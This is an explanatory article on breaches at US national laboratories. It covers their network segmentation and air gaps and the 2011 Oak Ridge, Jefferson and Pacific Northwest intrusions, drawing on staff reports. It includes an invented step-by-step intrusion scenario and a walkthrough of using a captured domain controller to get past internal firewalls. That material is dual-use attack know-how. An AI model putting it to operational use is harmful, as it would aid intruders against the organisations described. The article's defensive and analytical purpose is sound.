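# Network breaches at US national laboratories that host supercomputers

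## The laboratories, their supercomputers and their separate networks

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Their staff design nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and experimental reactors, and operate some of the fastest computers in the world. The laboratories also have ordinary office systems for email, payroll, personnel files and public websites. Intruders, several of them linked to foreign states, have repeatedly broken into these office systems since the early 2000s. Some laboratories disconnected themselves from the internet while they investigated.

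A laboratory's business network is made up of its office systems. Its research systems are the supercomputers, clusters, scientific data stores and instrument controls. The main question about these break-ins is how far intruders got from the business network towards the research systems, and public accounts rarely contain a definite answer. The question also matters to companies that train large AI models, because they have much the same layout, with very valuable computing a few network hops from ordinary offices.

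### Owners and operators

The department hires a contractor to run each of its laboratories and employ the staff, except at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which has federal staff. The contractor may be a company, a university or a consortium. Battelle Energy Alliance runs Idaho National Laboratory, and in February 2026 it let go a group of staff there, probably fewer than 50, according to the East Idaho News article *Another DOE contractor at INL reduces staff by about 50 employees* (2026). A different contractor at the same site, the Idaho Environmental Coalition, employs around 1,600 people on nuclear waste cleanup. A site can therefore have several employers, presumably with separate staff records, so a report that "Idaho" has lost data may concern only one of them.

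The contractors that run the laboratories also change. Los Alamos National Security ran Los Alamos in 2011 and was responsible for its networks during the break-ins of the early 2010s. Triad National Security has run the laboratory since 2018. Commissions that have reviewed the laboratories have long disagreed about whether contractor operation makes security better or worse.

Three of the sites are weapons laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has campuses in both states. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department, oversees them. The department's Office of Science oversees ten others, including Oak Ridge, Argonne, Berkeley, Pacific Northwest and Jefferson. Much of the work at these laboratories is open science, meant for publication and often done with outside researchers. Idaho, which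 works on nuclear energy, belongs to neither group.

### The machines

A supercomputer is a very large number of processors joined by a fast internal network to work on one calculation. The usual measure is TOP500, a twice-yearly world ranking based on how fast each machine solves a huge set of linear equations. A petaflop/s is a million billion arithmetic operations a second, and a machine that reaches a thousand petaflop/s is called exascale. The figures below come from the June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026).

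| Machine | Laboratory | Overseer | World rank | Speed (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | 2 | 1,809 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Office of Science | 3 | 1,353 |
| Aurora | Argonne | Office of Science | 4 | 1,012 |
| Tuolumne | Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | 14 | 208 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | NNSA | 26 | 99 |
| Perlmutter | Berkeley | Office of Science | 34 | 79 |

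El Capitan led the TOP500 ranking until June 2026, when LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, displaced it. According to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), LineShine was the world's fifth exascale system; the laboratories have three of the five. In November, TOP500 (2026) announced that the top ten had not changed. Sandia appears much further down the list, with a cluster installed in 2025 ranked 216th in June. The ranking covers only machines whose owners submit a result, so a low or missing entry is weak evidence about what a weapons laboratory has.

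The US government uses El Capitan to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons (The Express Tribune, 2026). Tuolumne, at the same laboratory, has the same types of processor and internal network but is roughly a ninth as fast. El Capitan is on a classified network, while Tuolumne is used for unclassified research and outside collaborators can have accounts on it.

### Three tiers at a weapons laboratory

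A weapons laboratory groups its computers by how sensitive their data is and gives each group its own network. The open network is for work with outside partners. The protected network is for unclassified material that the laboratory wants to keep private, and it often includes the office computers. The classified network is for weapons data and other secrets. Dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest is called segmentation, and these tiers are its strictest form at these sites. Laboratories use different names for these networks, which makes breach reports harder to follow.

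Los Alamos identifies its networks by colour, as Mohd-Yusof (2011) explained to a workshop of geoscientists in *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos*. The turquoise network, formally the Open Collaborative Network, let partners log in from the internet through a single relay machine. Its file storage was separate from the yellow network's, and the rules barred export-controlled code and data from it. The yellow network, formally the Unclassified Protected Network, was the default for the laboratory's unclassified computers. A firewall (a filter that decides which connections may pass) protected it from the internet. Staff elsewhere needed strong proof of identity to get in, and foreign nationals needed specific approval. The red network, formally the Secure Restricted Network, held the classified machines, and Mohd-Yusof described it as "physically disconnected from any other network".

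By his figures, the classified machines totalled about 2.5 petaflop/s and the unclassified ones 0.31, an eighth as much. But five of the unclassified clusters were on yellow, the default network for the rest of the laboratory's unclassified computers. An intruder who reached yellow through an office machine would have been inside the same firewall as those five clusters.

An air gap isolates the red network. No cable or radio link joins it to anything outside its boundary, so an intruder on the internet cannot connect to it. The boundary encloses classified machines at several laboratories, and those machines are connected to each other. *Connecting LANL HPC Platforms*, a set of instructions from Livermore Computing, the group that runs Livermore's supercomputers, explains how to log in from a classified machine at Livermore to Crossroads and Tycho, two classified machines at Los Alamos.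 Users can copy files between the sites over a link called SecureNet. A user who has already logged in at Livermore holds an electronic ticket that Los Alamos accepts without another password.

Livermore's Open Computing Facility, which includes Tuolumne, has a Collaboration Zone and a Restricted Zone. Users can reach most of the Collaboration Zone from the public internet, generally with a PIN and a one-time code from a small device called a token. The Restricted Zone requires a separate token, and users must connect through the laboratory's VPN (an encrypted tunnel into its network) or from an equivalent network at another weapons laboratory, according to Livermore Computing's *Access Prerequisites*. Some accounts belonging to Los Alamos and Sandia staff need no token.

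Both zones may hold export-controlled information. Livermore Computing allows controlled nuclear information and data on naval nuclear propulsion, which are unclassified but sensitive, only in the Restricted Zone. An intruder who reaches only Livermore's open tier may therefore still find export-controlled data, which Los Alamos in 2011 kept off its turquoise network.

Access between the zones is strictly limited in one direction. According to Livermore Computing's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*, a user on a Collaboration Zone machine may not log in to a Restricted Zone machine, open its archives, or use the laboratory's office services. The ban on office services protects the business network from the supercomputers' outside users. Accounts of breaches tend to focus on traffic from the business network to the supercomputers.

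Livermore's unclassified supercomputers used to be on the laboratory's office network, known there too as yellow. Livermore Computing's undated *Bulletin 465* announced that they would move to their own enclave to support collaboration with outside partners. Livermore Computing's *Bulletin 468* adds that the new Collaboration Zone would admit foreign nationals, including those from countries the department treats as sensitive. That access probably explains why the machines could not stay on the same network as payroll. The bulletins present the separation as a way to admit more users, though it also protects the supercomputers from an intruder in the office network.

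El Capitan is in the Secure Computing Facility, which Livermore Computing describes as physically isolated from the open facility. A user needs a Q clearance, the department's permission to see nuclear weapons secrets. New users set up their first password in person at a help desk or, if they are away from Livermore, receive it by post, according to Livermore Computing's *New Account Setup*. Livermore has a third network, iSNSI, for secret national security information, with a supercomputer called Pinot.

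Information still crosses an air gap, because people have to move programs and data in and results out. Livermore offers approved users a service that transfers files from the unclassified side to iSNSI. It also has shared offices where people without a classified connection at their own desks can use workstations that give access to both classified and unclassified networks. An air gap needs guarding at crossings like these, where a careless or disloyal employee is at least as great a danger as an attacker in another country.

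Livermore Computing's *Overview* of accounts at the three weapons laboratories lists two Sandia networks, the unclassified SRN and the classified SCN. At Los Alamos, however, SRN stood for the classified red network. Staff at one weapons laboratory request accounts at another through a web form, which Sandia limits to users from a list of named sites. *Red Storm Infrastructure*, a 2005 conference paper, describes an earlier Sandia supercomputer as "dual-headed", with connections to two separate networks, one for unclassified and one for classified work. Sandia generally had to duplicate on the classified network any service it offered on the unclassified one.

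All of this comes from instructions and talks for users, which are good evidence of how the laboratories meant their networks to work but much weaker evidence that nobody had left an unsecured way into them.

### Outside users at an open-science laboratory

Berkeley's supercomputing centre, NERSC, is a user facility, where researchers from elsewhere apply for time on the machines. Berkeley Lab (2026) reported more than 11,000 users and expected the centre's next large machine, Doudna, to go into service in late 2026. Most users log in over the internet from universities and other laboratories, so the centre has to accept connections from outside computers and distinguish real users from people who have stolen their credentials.

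Berkeley Lab divides its network into four enclaves, grouping computers by who manages them and by the harm that would follow if their data leaked, changed or became unavailable. The lab uses this logical division to decide which security controls each group needs. The enclaves are not necessarily separated by a physical gap like the one around El Capitan.

At Livermore, anyone with an account and a token can also reach most of the Collaboration Zone from the public internet. The difference is that Livermore has additional machines behind that zone, which these users cannot reach.

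### From an office email to a supercomputer account

The vocabulary of network break-ins is easiest to learn from a case. This one is invented, and so is the laboratory.

On 3 March a travel clerk gets an email about the hotel bill for a workshop that her group held in February. The intruder wrote it for her and two colleagues. This is spear-phishing, or deceptive email written for particular recipients to make them open a file or link. The mail filter, the first barrier, lets the message through because it doesn't resemble any known attack on the filter's list. She opens the attachment. Her computer has every available update, which should be the second barrier, but the attachment exploits a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has released a fix. A small program starts running on her machine and contacts a server that the intruder controls. The firewall,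 a third barrier, blocks strangers from connecting in, but it lets staff browse the web, and the program's traffic looks like browsing.

The intruder finds little of interest on a travel clerk's computer except the saved login of a technician who repaired it in January. He uses that login to enter a file server and then machines in two other buildings. This spread from the first compromised machine to others is called lateral movement. Segmentation would have slowed it, but the invented laboratory has one flat office network. One of the machines belongs to an administrator, and from there the intruder takes over the domain controller, the server that controls who may log in to an organisation's Windows machines and with what rights. He can then pose as anyone in the offices and is no longer bound by the limits on individual staff accounts.

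He still has no access to the supercomputer, which runs a different operating system, has its own network and requires a one-time code from a token the user carries. So he picks a physicist who has an account, takes control of her desktop computer and waits for her to log in with the code. He then uses the connection she has opened to reach a login node, a shared machine where users edit files and submit jobs. There he has access to her files and her share of computing time. File permissions, the last barrier inside, keep him out of other people's data and away from the administrators' controls.

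Over the following weeks he copies her simulation code out through the office network in small encrypted pieces. Copying data out of a network without permission is called exfiltration, and the defense against it is to have someone watch outbound traffic. Someone notices on 12 May, 70 days after he first got in. The time between entry and detection is called the dwell time. Working out who he was, and whether he worked for a government, is called attribution. It can take years and may produce only a probable answer.

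At Livermore, this intruder could have reached a machine in the Collaboration Zone the same way. To go further, he would have needed a second victim with access to the Restricted Zone, and he could not have reached El Capitan unless someone carried something across the air gap for him. At Berkeley, he could have bypassed the office network and stolen the login of a university user, one of the 11,000 people with accounts.

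Intruders can get in through public web servers as well as email. An organisation puts these servers in a DMZ, a part of the network set apart from internal systems, and a flaw in one of them can give an intruder a foothold without any employee opening anything. Idaho's laboratory had such a case in 2020. Robert Roser, its head of cybersecurity, described it at a vendor's conference in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Idaho National Lab Cyber Breach Accelerates Shift to Zero Trust*.

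### The events

The table lists the main public cases in order of disclosure or occurrence. The case of the Los Alamos disks is the only one that did not involve a network intruder, but it led to official inquiries into how the laboratory kept track of its secrets.

| Date | Site | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | Sandia | Network intrusion |
| 2004 | Los Alamos | Report of missing classified disks |
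| 2005 | NNSA | Theft of personnel data |
| 2007 | Oak Ridge | Exposure of visitors' personal data |
| April 2011 | Oak Ridge | Intrusion and internet shutdown |
| July 2011 | Pacific Northwest and Jefferson | Intrusions at both laboratories |
| 2020 | Department of Energy and NNSA | SolarWinds compromise (network-management software) |
| 2022–23 | Several laboratories and their suppliers | Phishing of staff and breaches at vendors |
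| 2025 | NNSA | SharePoint compromise (Microsoft's document-sharing software) |
| 2020, public in 2026 | Idaho | Compromise of internet-facing servers |

The evidence about these events comes from the laboratories and their notices to victims, from companies and prosecutors who track the intruders, and from official inquiries, commissions and the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog. The laboratories have their own logs but also have reasons not to disclose them. Companies and prosecutors may know which servers an intruder used without knowing what data was taken. Auditors see the weaknesses present at the time of a test, which may not be the ones an intruder used.

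## What Oak Ridge staff reported about the April 2011 breach

Oak Ridge officials talked to reporters about the April 2011 breach while it was still going on. A year later, a staff member named Hartman described it in *Protecting Accelerator Control Systems in the Face of Sophisticated Cyber Attacks*, a conference paper for people who run particle accelerators. Hartman worked at the laboratory's Spallation Neutron Source, which fires protons at a metal target to release neutrons for research. The paper is a first-hand source for what happened to the accelerator's own network. For the office network, Hartman relied partly on press reports and took the number of phishing emails, for instance, from a Wired article, so the paper does not independently confirm that number.

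### From 7 April to 1 May

Barbara Penland, the laboratory's deputy director of communications, said the emails arrived on Thursday 7 April (Route Fifty, *Oak Ridge still without Internet access due to malware attack*, 2011). They looked like a notice from the benefits department and had a link for more information. Route Fifty also reported that US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, had warned of targeted phishing the day before the emails arrived.

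The link led to a web page that exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its monthly update on 12 April, five days after people clicked the link. A researcher, Stephen Fewer, had already demonstrated the flaw at a public hacking contest, according to Rashid (2011), in *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Breached by Phishing Email, IE Exploit*. The malware hid on machines it could infect and deleted itself from the others.

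Hartman writes that the link downloaded an executable file, which could then exploit an unpatched flaw in some Windows computers, whereas in the press version opening the page was enough. The press version is probably more reliable here, since it identifies the flaw, who found it and the update that fixed it, while Hartman covers the matter in half a sentence.

According to most accounts, two machines were infected. "One computer was set up in a way that gave access to our network," Penland told Route Fifty. Hartman explains that its user had enough rights on that computer and on others for the malware to spread. A follow-up in May, *Perfect storm for ORNL cyber attack* (2011), also listed one employee's "elevated" privileges among the causes. After that employee's click, the intruder seems not to have needed to look for an administrator's login.

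On Monday 11 April, staff noticed a server sending data out of the laboratory. They stopped the transfer and cleaned the server, according to Popular Science. Hartman reports that staff detected the intrusion on the fourth day and decided to monitor the systems to identify the type of attack. Both accounts can be true if staff cleaned one server and monitored the rest. Rashid reports in a shorter account that the malware lay dormant for a week before it sent anything, which is hard to reconcile with detection on the 11th.

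Malware elsewhere on the network became active on the evening of Friday 15 April and began sending data from several servers. In *Oak Ridge hit by cyber attack* (Hale, 2011), laboratory director Thom Mason said that managers decided around midnight to close the internet connection so that no data could leave during the clean-up. They also cut off external email.

Email came back on the evening of 19 April without attachments. *Oak Ridge National Lab Offline* (2011) reports that Mason had also expected a limit on the length of messages. Penland first hoped to have the internet back by the end of that week, then by the end of the next. The laboratory reconnected on 1 May, 16 days after the shutdown. Hartman adds that some restrictions on email lasted more than a month.

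The dwell time was therefore four days, measured to the first detection. Penland said in SC Media's *Department of Energy-funded lab silenced by APT attack* that staff had detected the attack almost immediately, which is accurate only if the time is counted from when the malware began to transmit.

### Emails, clicks and stolen data

Published counts of the phishing emails range from about 500 to 573. Penland said "over 500", and Hartman wrote "approximately 500". Rashid took a figure of about 530 from Wired, whose reporter had interviewed Thomas Zacharia, the laboratory's deputy director. Threatpost's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Cuts Off Internet, E-mail After Attack* took 573 from Computerworld, and Infopackets' *World's No. 2 Supercomputer Hit By Email Scam* attributed "more than 570" to a laboratory spokeswoman. "Over 500" has the best source, a named official speaking directly to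 a reporter. Of the more specific figures, 530, about a tenth of the workforce of 5,000, is the best choice because it came with matching counts of clicks and infections.

Wired reported 57 clicks. The follow-up in May reported 48 and said that one click, not two, had led to an infection. The follow-up may have drawn on a finished investigation. Hartman's estimate of "about 10 percent" fits either count.

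Estimates of how much data was stolen differ widely. Zacharia told Wired that the laboratory had lost "a few megabytes", and Rashid repeated this on 20 April. Penland told SC Media that the intruders had taken as much as one gigabyte, which is several hundred times more. She spoke on a Thursday while the laboratory was still offline, so her interview took place on 21 or 28 April, after Zacharia's. Her figure is the better one to use because staff had had longer to investigate, but she gave it as an upper limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, an entry in a public tracker of state-linked intrusions, gives "approximately one gigabyte". This figure probably comes from Penland's interview, with her upper limit restated as an estimate.

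Both officials added that the data was encrypted. Other Energy Department laboratories had sent experts to help decrypt it, according to Rashid. This suggests that the malware encrypted the files as it sent them out, so the encryption hid their contents from Oak Ridge's investigators but not from the thief. Zacharia would not say what the files were. The trade magazine eWEEK reported that one compromised system held non-sensitive data and a list of the laboratory's past and present projects. Such a list would help an intruder choose whom to email next.

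Mason called the attack an "advanced persistent threat", the industry term for a skilled intruder who picks a target and keeps attacking it. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Damballa told Rashid that organisations often apply the label to ordinary crime to imply that nobody could have stopped it. The method gives his view some support, since the attack used one deceptive email and one browser flaw. But Penland said the malware was built to collect technical information, which ordinary criminals have less use for than bank details. She said the laboratory did not know who was behind the attack. The Council on Foreign Relations lists China as the suspected sponsor.

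### The odds for a phishing campaign

According to Wired's counts, 57 of the 530 recipients clicked (10.8%), and two of those 57 clicks led to an infection (3.5%). The infection rate per email was therefore about 0.38%, which looks very low.

An intruder needs only one infection, however. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of having their machine infected, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one infection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 2/530 and *n* = 530, that is about 86%.

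| Assumed infections per 530 emails | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 2 (Wired's count) | 86% |
| 1 (the May follow-up's count) | 63% |
| 0.2 (a tenth of Wired's count) | 18% |

The last row shows the effect of a tenfold improvement, which the laboratory could achieve by training staff until about six of them clicked instead of 57, or by making a click ten times less likely to infect a machine. A campaign of the same size would still get in almost one time in five, and an intruder who sent ten such campaigns would again have an 86% chance of getting in.

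The 86% is a very rough estimate because it is based on only two infections. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average number of infections per campaign runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the chance of at least one infection could be anywhere from about one in five to nearly certain. The case is also public because the campaign worked. Penland said the laboratory's defenses usually stop such attacks, so the average campaign is presumably less likely to cause an infection.

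Recipients' chances of infection are not independent. Someone who spots the fake email may warn nearby colleagues, and computers running the same version of the same browser share its vulnerabilities. For a given average number of infections, this clustering makes it more likely that no computers are infected, but it also means that more are infected when an attack succeeds.

The middle row's rate of one in 530 is also a rough estimate for infecting somebody with administrator's rights, because only one of the infected machines gave the malware wide access. A laboratory can lower that rate, even if staff respond to email as before, by having administrators read their mail from accounts with no special rights.

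### What segmentation did

A single connection, through a restrictive firewall, joined the accelerator's control network to the rest of Oak Ridge. Staff physically disconnected this link shortly after they detected the intrusion. The accelerator then ran normally, with a one-megawatt beam on its target and all its protection and safety systems working. Other parts of the laboratory that had their own network segments also suffered less disruption, though they too lost their connections outside the laboratory.

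Hartman reports that the attack "greatly impacted" the laboratory's email and web services. According to eWEEK, the main public website stayed up because it was on a different network, although some of the laboratory's other sites were unavailable.

The control network needed the protection. Hartman explains that many industrial devices on such a network have little security of their own, and that any program that can reach one over the network may be able to operate it. Staff also install updates late, because an update can interrupt the machine. Security therefore depends almost entirely on who can get onto the network.

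This is good evidence that a segmented network lets work continue during a breach, but weaker evidence that segmentation stops an intruder who wants to get through. Nobody has reported that the intruders tried to cross the firewall, and Hartman thought an accelerator's control network was an unlikely target for espionage because physicists publish their machines' designs and operating parameters anyway.

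### Jaguar

Jaguar was Oak Ridge's main supercomputer and ranked second in the world at the time. Officials maintained that the attack was aimed at business systems, and Threatpost reported that Jaguar appeared to be unaffected. According to eWEEK, the targeted system had no connection to any of the supercomputers or to databases of classified or sensitive information, but this describes only one system, and the malware had reached several servers. SC Media also reported that the supercomputer was untouched, but it described a 20-petaflop machine that was not yet finished, while Jaguar had a peak of 2.33 petaflops.

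The supercomputing centre's own reports offer a partial check. *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment, FY11 Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility* (Bland, Hack and colleagues, 2011) gives two measures for Jaguar from January to June. Overall availability, the share of all hours in which the machine was up, was 88.7%. Scheduled availability, which excludes planned maintenance, was 93.9%. Over 181 days, these figures imply about ten days of planned downtime and ten of unplanned, neither long enough to contain a 16-day outage. The centre attributed the unplanned stops largely to failing voltage regulators, which had been interrupting the machine more than twice a week.

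So Jaguar very probably kept computing while the laboratory was offline, but its outside users may not have been able to reach it. Remote access to the laboratory's network was off, and if that included access to Jaguar, the centre did not count it as downtime. The centre's August 2011 list of risks rated network outages "low". The planned remedy was a second physical path to the internet, which would not restore access when the laboratory disconnected itself deliberately.

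The same report's short chapter on cyber security does not mention the April breach. It records that the department renewed the centre's authority to operate on 21 June, seven weeks after the laboratory reconnected. The authority covered sensitive, proprietary and export-controlled data, so Jaguar's users could have had files that a foreign government would want. Bland, Hack and colleagues (2012), in *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment, CY 2011*, do not include a cyber incident among the risks that had materialised during the year, which were a shortage of disks after floods in Thailand, slow file-system performance and the long illness or incapacity of a group leader.

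These reports support the officials' account as far as they go. An intruder who had shut down or damaged Jaguar would have left a mark in the availability figures. One who had used a scientist's login to copy files would not, although he would have needed more than a stolen password, as the centre issued its users with RSA tokens for logging in. (RSA, the company that makes the tokens, had itself just suffered a similar phishing attack.)

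### Watching the intruder or disconnecting at once

Oak Ridge staff found the intrusion on 11 April and cut the internet connection on 15 April. By watching an intruder before disconnecting, staff can learn which machines respond to the intruder, what data the intruder is looking for and where it is sent. The first infected machine they find is rarely the only one, and if they clean only that machine, the intruder may return through another they missed. Oak Ridge did have dormant malware on other servers.

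While staff watched, the intruder had four more days of access, and a second round of data left on the Friday evening. How much of the gigabyte left in those four days is unknown. Watching is safe only if the intruder sends data slowly or staff can block each transfer as it starts, because a theft can finish before staff react. At ten gigabits a second, the speed of a link the supercomputing centre was then using for tests, a gigabyte takes less than a second to send.

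Disconnecting stopped the loss but left the laboratory without the internet for 16 days. Penland thought the laboratory was functioning "fairly well". People who needed the internet worked from home, and those on site used fax machines and telephones more. Outside contractors could not get into the laboratory's systems. The IT staff had to scan portable devices such as thumb drives in case malware had copied itself onto them.

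Disconnecting earlier would probably not have shortened the disconnection, because staff would still have had to find the dormant malware, with less information, before they could safely reconnect. It would have prevented the loss of whatever data left the network on April 15. Waiting a few days to learn more was defensible for project lists and other office files. It would be much harder to defend if a single file were worth more than everything else on the network, because one successful transfer would be enough to lose it. Other laboratories faced the same decision in July 2011 and also disconnected.

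Oak Ridge staff cut off the accelerator's control network almost at once and kept watching the office network. They could do both only because the two networks met at a single point.

While the accelerator was isolated, staff could monitor it only from the central control room, because the read-only tools they normally used elsewhere had stopped working. Specialists could no longer log in from outside to diagnose or repair faults. Hartman described this as mostly an inconvenience over several weeks, but expected the problems to grow the longer the isolation lasted. Test systems were already falling out of sync with the live ones, and the software for analysing the accelerator's performance was harder to use. People were also more tempted to transfer data on memory sticks, which can bring in the malware that the isolation is meant to keep out.

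Hartman advised designing in advance for the next disconnection. Most outside users of an accelerator's data only need to read it, so a gateway that sends readings out but lets no commands in is enough for them. The few specialists who need a direct login should have one, protected by one-time passwords or a series of intermediate machines. Hartman wanted this login to be "inconvenient by design" so that they would use it only when they had to.

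## What Pacific Northwest and Jefferson reported about the July 2011 breaches

Two more laboratories disconnected from the internet two months after Oak Ridge reconnected. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state had about 4,900 staff, and roughly half of its work was research on national and homeland security. Jefferson Lab in Virginia, formally the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility, had 720 employees and worked on nuclear physics, according to Route Fifty's *Cyberattacks take two Energy labs offline*.

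Jefferson's staff gave the more detailed accounts. In *Jefferson Lab Cyber Security Event*, Morris and Kowalski (2012) presented a dated timeline to network managers from other laboratories. McGuckin's *Review of Cyber-Security Event on Jefferson Lab's Accelerator Network* (2011) covers the part of the network that he helped to run. The two timelines agree, but they probably share a source, because McGuckin thanked Kowalski for his help. Trade journalists reported Pacific Northwest's account from an interview with its chief information officer, Jerry Johnson, and a conference talk he gave.

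### Jefferson from 24 May to 1 July

Morris and Kowalski write that the attack appeared to begin in mid-April at several of the department's sites. Malware was sending data out of Oak Ridge in the same week. They do not explain what connects the sites. The first event they report at Jefferson is on 24 May, when intruders compromised two of its public web servers.

McGuckin labels the next five weeks both "no activity" and "recon", presumably because investigators found few traces of the intruders doing more than looking around. On 28 June the intruders obtained domain administrator rights, which gave them control of the laboratory's Windows logins. They copied data out in the early morning of 29 June, 30 June or both, and staff detected the attack on the morning of 30 June.

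The intruders therefore went undetected for 37 days, compared with four at Oak Ridge. They did not control the logins for the first 35 days, and discovery in that time would probably have limited the damage to little more than two web servers. Once they had administrator's rights, they needed at most two days to find and remove data. Neither account explains how they got those rights after breaching a web server. McGuckin wrote that the investigation was continuing and that he could not discuss many aspects of it.

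Jefferson's staff disconnected the laboratory in stages. On the morning of 30 June they cut off internet access for every area that held sensitive information. That afternoon they blocked everything except incoming traffic and email, and increased their monitoring. Shortly before noon on 1 July, Roy Whitney, the laboratory's chief information officer, told staff to switch off all non-essential computers before going home (Whitney 2011, *Network Status 7/1*). That afternoon Jefferson's staff learned that Pacific Northwest was also under attack. They then blocked all internet access except email and limited access to a set of physics computing clusters. Whitney's notices to staff and outside users give an almost daily record of the recovery.

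This was a compromise between watching the intruder, as Oak Ridge did for four days, and disconnecting everything at once. The areas with the most sensitive information went offline within hours, and staff could still study traffic on the rest. The method depends on knowing beforehand where the sensitive information is.

### Pacific Northwest's two intrusions

Johnson told a reporter in July that the intruders had first broken into public web servers, according to Dark Reading's *Attack On PNNL Started At Public Web Servers*. The servers held only published information, so government standards classed them as "low impact" and required minimal security. That rating is based on the harm that would follow if a server's own contents leaked or changed, but the contents mattered little in this attack. The intruders exploited a bug in the server and added code that attacked visitors' computers through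 a zero-day in Adobe Flash, then a common browser add-on. Some visitors were laboratory employees browsing from inside the network, and the intruders explored the network from their infected workstations for weeks.

Johnson described the second intrusion at a conference in September, as reported in Dark Reading's *Exec Share Lessons Learned From Recent Cyberattack* (2011). A different group sent spear-phishing emails to a major business partner that shared network resources with Pacific Northwest. The group obtained a privileged account and used it to compromise a root domain controller that the partner and the laboratory shared. The intruders set off an alarm when they tried to create and raise account privileges, and the laboratory decided to disconnect within hours.

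An alarm on new privileges is useful because few people at a laboratory have reason to create them, so false alarms should be rare. Jefferson's intruders gained their privileges on 28 June, but staff noticed only on 30 June, after the intruders had taken data. A similar alarm might have given Jefferson time to disconnect before losing data. It would not have gone off if the intruders had stolen an existing administrator's password instead.

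Johnson did not name the partner. Battelle Memorial Institute, which runs Pacific Northwest for the department, also came under attack on 1 July and shut down its email and outside access over the weekend. Its spokeswoman told Route Fifty that she could not comment on whether the attacks were connected. Battelle fits Johnson's description and the dates match, but identifying it as the partner is an inference. Johnson is also the only source for the claim that there were two groups. The published details would fit a single group that got in two ways, though Johnson had seen the forensic evidence. He would not discuss who was responsible.

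### How a captured domain controller defeats internal firewalls

A domain controller checks the logins for a group of Windows computers, called a domain. Suppose that an invented laboratory has put its finance office behind a firewall, so that computers elsewhere on the site cannot open connections to finance machines. An intruder in the library's network has taken over the domain controller. He can get into finance as follows:

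1. The finance firewall has to let finance computers contact the domain controller. Otherwise nobody in finance could log in.
2. Those computers also download settings from the controller over permitted connections, by default about every hour and a half. The settings can include programs to run, so the intruder adds one of his own.
3. A finance computer downloads the program and runs it with full rights. The firewall has handled only a routine request from a finance computer to a server that it needs.
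4. The program opens a connection out to the intruder, who can now work from inside the finance network.
5. He wants the payroll server. The controller stores a scrambled version, or hash, of each user's password, along with the keys that protect login tickets. With these he can log in as the payroll manager, and his login looks the same as hers.

The firewall would normally allow every connection in this example, but blocking outbound traffic could still stop the attacker at the fourth step. McGuckin reports that outbound traffic from Jefferson's accelerator network to the internet was "completely open" before the breach.

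A breach is worse when it reaches a root domain controller, because organisations can join several Windows domains together, and by default whoever controls the root domain can obtain rights in all the others. At Pacific Northwest, this meant that an email to somebody at another organisation was enough to put the laboratory's logins at risk. None of the laboratory's staff needed to click on anything, so better training for them would not have helped.

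Morris and Kowalski concluded that firewalls and segmentation work, but that laboratories also need to segment Windows and authentication (checking users' identities). In the invented laboratory, finance would have its own domain and administrators, and would not accept logins from the main domain. The intruder in the library would then have to break in a second time to reach finance. Some staff would have two accounts, and the laboratory would have to maintain two systems. The separation would also fail if an administrator used the same password for both domains.

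Shared authentication can be a problem on Unix as well as Windows. Jefferson's accelerator staff used NIS, an old system for sharing account details between Unix machines. It let users list everyone's password hashes, so an intruder with access could copy the list and test guesses on his own computer. The accelerator network also had an account that synchronised files between its sections and had full administrator's powers without needing a password. Anyone who took it over could probably have crossed the boundaries between those sections. McGuckin does not report that the intruders used either weakness. He and his colleagues removed the account's powers and planned to move password checking to Kerberos, a system based on encrypted tickets.

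### Rebuilding the login system

Jefferson's staff built a new Windows domain rather than search the old one for every change an intruder might have made. An intruder with domain administrator rights can create hidden accounts, copy every password hash and change settings on any machine in the domain. Finding every such change is slow, and missing one may let him back in. The staff also set up a new certificate authority, the server that signs the digital certificates on smartcards, then changed all passwords and reissued all smartcards. They presumably replaced the authority and the cards because a certificate that an intruder had issued to himself could have kept working after a password change.

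Staff had already planned much of this work as 18 months of security upgrades. Morris and Kowalski called the project "shovel ready" and wrote that on 2 and 3 July staff condensed it into five to eight days of work. The staff were carrying out an existing design under pressure, so a laboratory without one would probably need longer.

In *Network Status 7/5 ~1pm*, Whitney planned to take the central Windows services down briefly that evening. In *Network Status 7/5 ~9:00 pm*, he postponed the move by a day to allow more quality checks. A thunderstorm then knocked out the power twice on 6 July and delayed it by another day. The move took place on the evening of 7 July, and Whitney reported in *Network Status 7/7 ~10:30 pm* that it was going very well.

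The same notice told people not to change their passwords until they had instructions. Anyone who changed a password on the old domain would have given the new password to a server that the intruders had controlled. Staff could begin changing their passwords on 9 July. In *Network Status 7/9 ~5:30 pm*, Whitney promised to restore internet connectivity at 3 pm on Monday 11 July if enough people had changed their passwords by then, and to delay it by a day if they had not. *Network Status 7/11 ~4:30 pm* reported that enough people had changed their passwords and that the laboratory had begun to suspend the remaining accounts.

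Full access took longer than the promise suggested. On 12 July, staff could visit a short list of approved sites through an intermediate server. *Network Status 7/12 ~12:30 pm* lists examples, including other laboratories and archives of physics papers. Whitney announced in *Network Status 7/15 ~12:30 pm* that general web access had returned to standard desktops that day, but not to the accelerator and business services, which needed separate arrangements. By 5 August, most scientists, engineers and technicians had ordinary access, while everyone else still had to use central machines or the approved list (*Network Status 8/5*). The restriction makes sense, since office staff handle financial and personal data and have less need to browse freely.

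| Service | Jefferson | Pacific Northwest |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Kept running; webmail back 11 July | Internal 5 July, external 6 July |
| Public website | Temporary version 6 July | Still down 11 July |
| Staff web access | Approved sites 12 July, general access from 15 July | Still down 11 July |

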